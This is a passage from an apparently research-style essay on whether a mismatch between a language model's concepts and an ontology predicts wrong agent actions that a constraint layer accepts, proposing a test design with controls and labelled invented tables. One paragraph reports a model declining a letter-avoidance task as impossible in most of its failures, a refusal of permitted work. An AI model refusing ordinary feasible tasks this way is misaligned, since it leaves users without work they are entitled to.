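The two measures can even conflict. Gemma's unembedding vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are similar, which fits their place as siblings in a taxonomy but counts as interference. A model that placed the two vectors at right angles would have a lower interference score without matching the taxonomy any better. Interference also depends on which concepts a task combines, whereas a mismatch with a graph depends only on a concept and its links.

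Research on images has a similar limitation. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (October 2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues studied models that connect an image network to a language model. They left several everyday concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, out of the paired images and texts used to connect the two parts. Each part already recognised these concepts on its own, but the combined model LLaVA-1.5-7B named them in 21.5% of the test images, compared with 87.3% after training on all the data.

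Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image networks. Versions whose image and language representations were more alike did better on four tests of common failures. The correlation was close to zero on two tests that mainly require reasoning, so better image networks alone do not explain the correlation on the other four. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that correcting the misalignment reduces the failures. Their measure also compares two learned representations, not a model with a curated graph.

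### Two kinds of study that rarely meet

No published study appears to measure both how far a model's concepts depart from an ontology and how often the same model fails under that ontology's rules. The closest work, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), predicts wrong tool calls from hidden states. It compares the hidden state for a request with one vector for each available tool. When the two best-matching vectors are almost equally similar to the hidden state, the model is more likely to choose the wrong tool.

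In four models, the AUC of this gap was between 0.61 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The gap did better than the model's confidence in the first token of a tool's name on three of the four models, but about the same as its confidence in the full name. Future studies of mismatch should therefore compare hidden-state scores with confidence, because the scores may add nothing to it. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, which is too few to show which tools cause the most errors.

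*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) trains linear probes to detect tool-calling errors and finds that probes on the middle layers also detect types of error absent from their training data. This is good evidence that hidden states contain general signs of a wrong call. But the probes are trained on examples of errors, not on an ontology, so they don't show whether a mismatched concept caused the error.

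The gap exists partly because researchers need a model's weights to read its hidden states. The studies of geometry and steering therefore used open models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, while many studies of behaviour under rules use proprietary ones. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), for example, tests mostly proprietary models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 36 kinds of constraint.

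Results from one group may not apply to the other. One constraint in that study is to write without a certain letter. In 443 of its 493 failures, GPT-5.2 declined because it judged the task impossible, and its explanation contained the forbidden letter. The open model DeepSeek V4 Pro did this in only three of 628 failures. Because the two models fail in different ways, a score that predicts failures in one might not predict them in the other.

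Researchers could already use some of the work on checks to test whether a mismatch in concepts predicts failure. Five of the seven models that Orzechowski and colleagues tested on knowledge graphs are open, so researchers could measure the models' internal concepts and compare the results with the wrong answers that the checks missed.

### A direct test

A direct test would use an open model as an agent that creates and changes records under an ontology with several hundred classes. Before the agent starts, researchers would give each class c a mismatch score, such as

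m_c = (links of c that a probe reads wrongly) / (links of c tested).

The links should include both true ones and false ones, such as "a vendor is a kind of customer". If the probe misclassifies three of ten links for "vendor", the score is 0.3. The probe's training data must exclude the class and its close relatives. Repeating the calculation with a shuffled graph would show how much of the score reflects the ontology and how much reflects the difficulty of reading any label from that class's hidden states.

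For each class, the outcome would be the share of the agent's actions that are wrong but that the constraint layer accepts. As an invented example, suppose the agent handles 100 new vendors.

| What the agent records | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor (correct) | 80 | 5 |
| Customer (wrong) | 10 | 0 |
| Auditor (wrong) | 0 | 5 |

The outcome for "vendor" is 10%. The overall error rate, 15%, would be less useful here because it includes five errors that the constraint layer stopped. A count of rejected calls would be even less useful. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of agents on long tasks, finds no significant correlation between how often a model's tool calls fail and how often it completes its tasks.

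Orzechowski and colleagues' checker returns "unknown" when there is too little evidence to accept or reject an action, for instance because a value has no stated class. A direct test should count these actions separately, since the checker didn't approve them.

Someone who did not build the ontology should judge which actions are wrong, using the organisation's written definitions. If that person judged actions against the ontology instead, its mistakes could raise the mismatch score and also make some of the agent's correct actions look like errors. Mismatch and error rates would then correlate even if the model's concepts had no effect on its actions.

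The tasks should also include classes that are easy to confuse, because models extend properties partly by similarity and not only by class membership. If every wrong option were obviously unrelated, the models would make few errors to predict.

### Controls and an invented result

Three other explanations would need controls. Models may do worse on rare words, be less confident about certain classes, or simply be bad at the task with or without a constraint layer. A standard way to separate these is to fit the equation

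log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = b₀ + b₁m_c + b₂f_c + b₃q_c + b₄u_c,

where p_c is the probability of an accepted but wrong action, f_c is the logarithm of the word's frequency, q_c is the model's average confidence and u_c is its accuracy without the constraint layer. Researchers would fit the equation on some branches of the ontology and test it on others. The mismatch score is useful if including it improves the predictions for the held-out classes.

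The last control, holding unconstrained accuracy fixed, removes part of the effect under study if mismatched concepts cause errors both with and without a constraint layer. The researchers should therefore report results with this control, to show whether mismatch helps to predict accepted errors in particular, and without it, to show whether mismatch helps to predict errors at all.

The next table, also with invented numbers, shows why the controls matter. It covers 100 held-out classes with low mismatch and 100 with high mismatch. Common names belong to 80 of the low-mismatch classes and 20 of the high-mismatch classes, and the rest have rare names. The agent performs 100 actions for each class.

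| Share of actions wrong but accepted | Low mismatch | High mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 6% | 12% |
| Possible result A: common names | 4% | 4% |
| Possible result A: rare names | 14% | 14% |
| Possible result B: common names | 5% | 8% |
| Possible result B: rare names | 10% | 13% |

Both possible results give the same totals. In result A, the whole difference of six percentage points arises because mismatched classes tend to have rare names, so mismatch has no predictive value once we know how common the name is. In result B, half of that difference, three points, remains among common names and among rare names.

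Such a difference would be hard to see in any single class, because an error rate of 8% measured over 100 actions has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Having many classes is therefore more important for the test than having many actions in each class.

Result B would still be a correlation. To test whether the mismatch causes the errors, researchers could steer the hidden state towards the correct class and repeat the same tasks. If accepted errors became less frequent, and random changes of the same size did not have this effect, the mismatch would be a likely cause. If the errors stayed the same, the mismatch score might still be useful for flagging records for a person to check.
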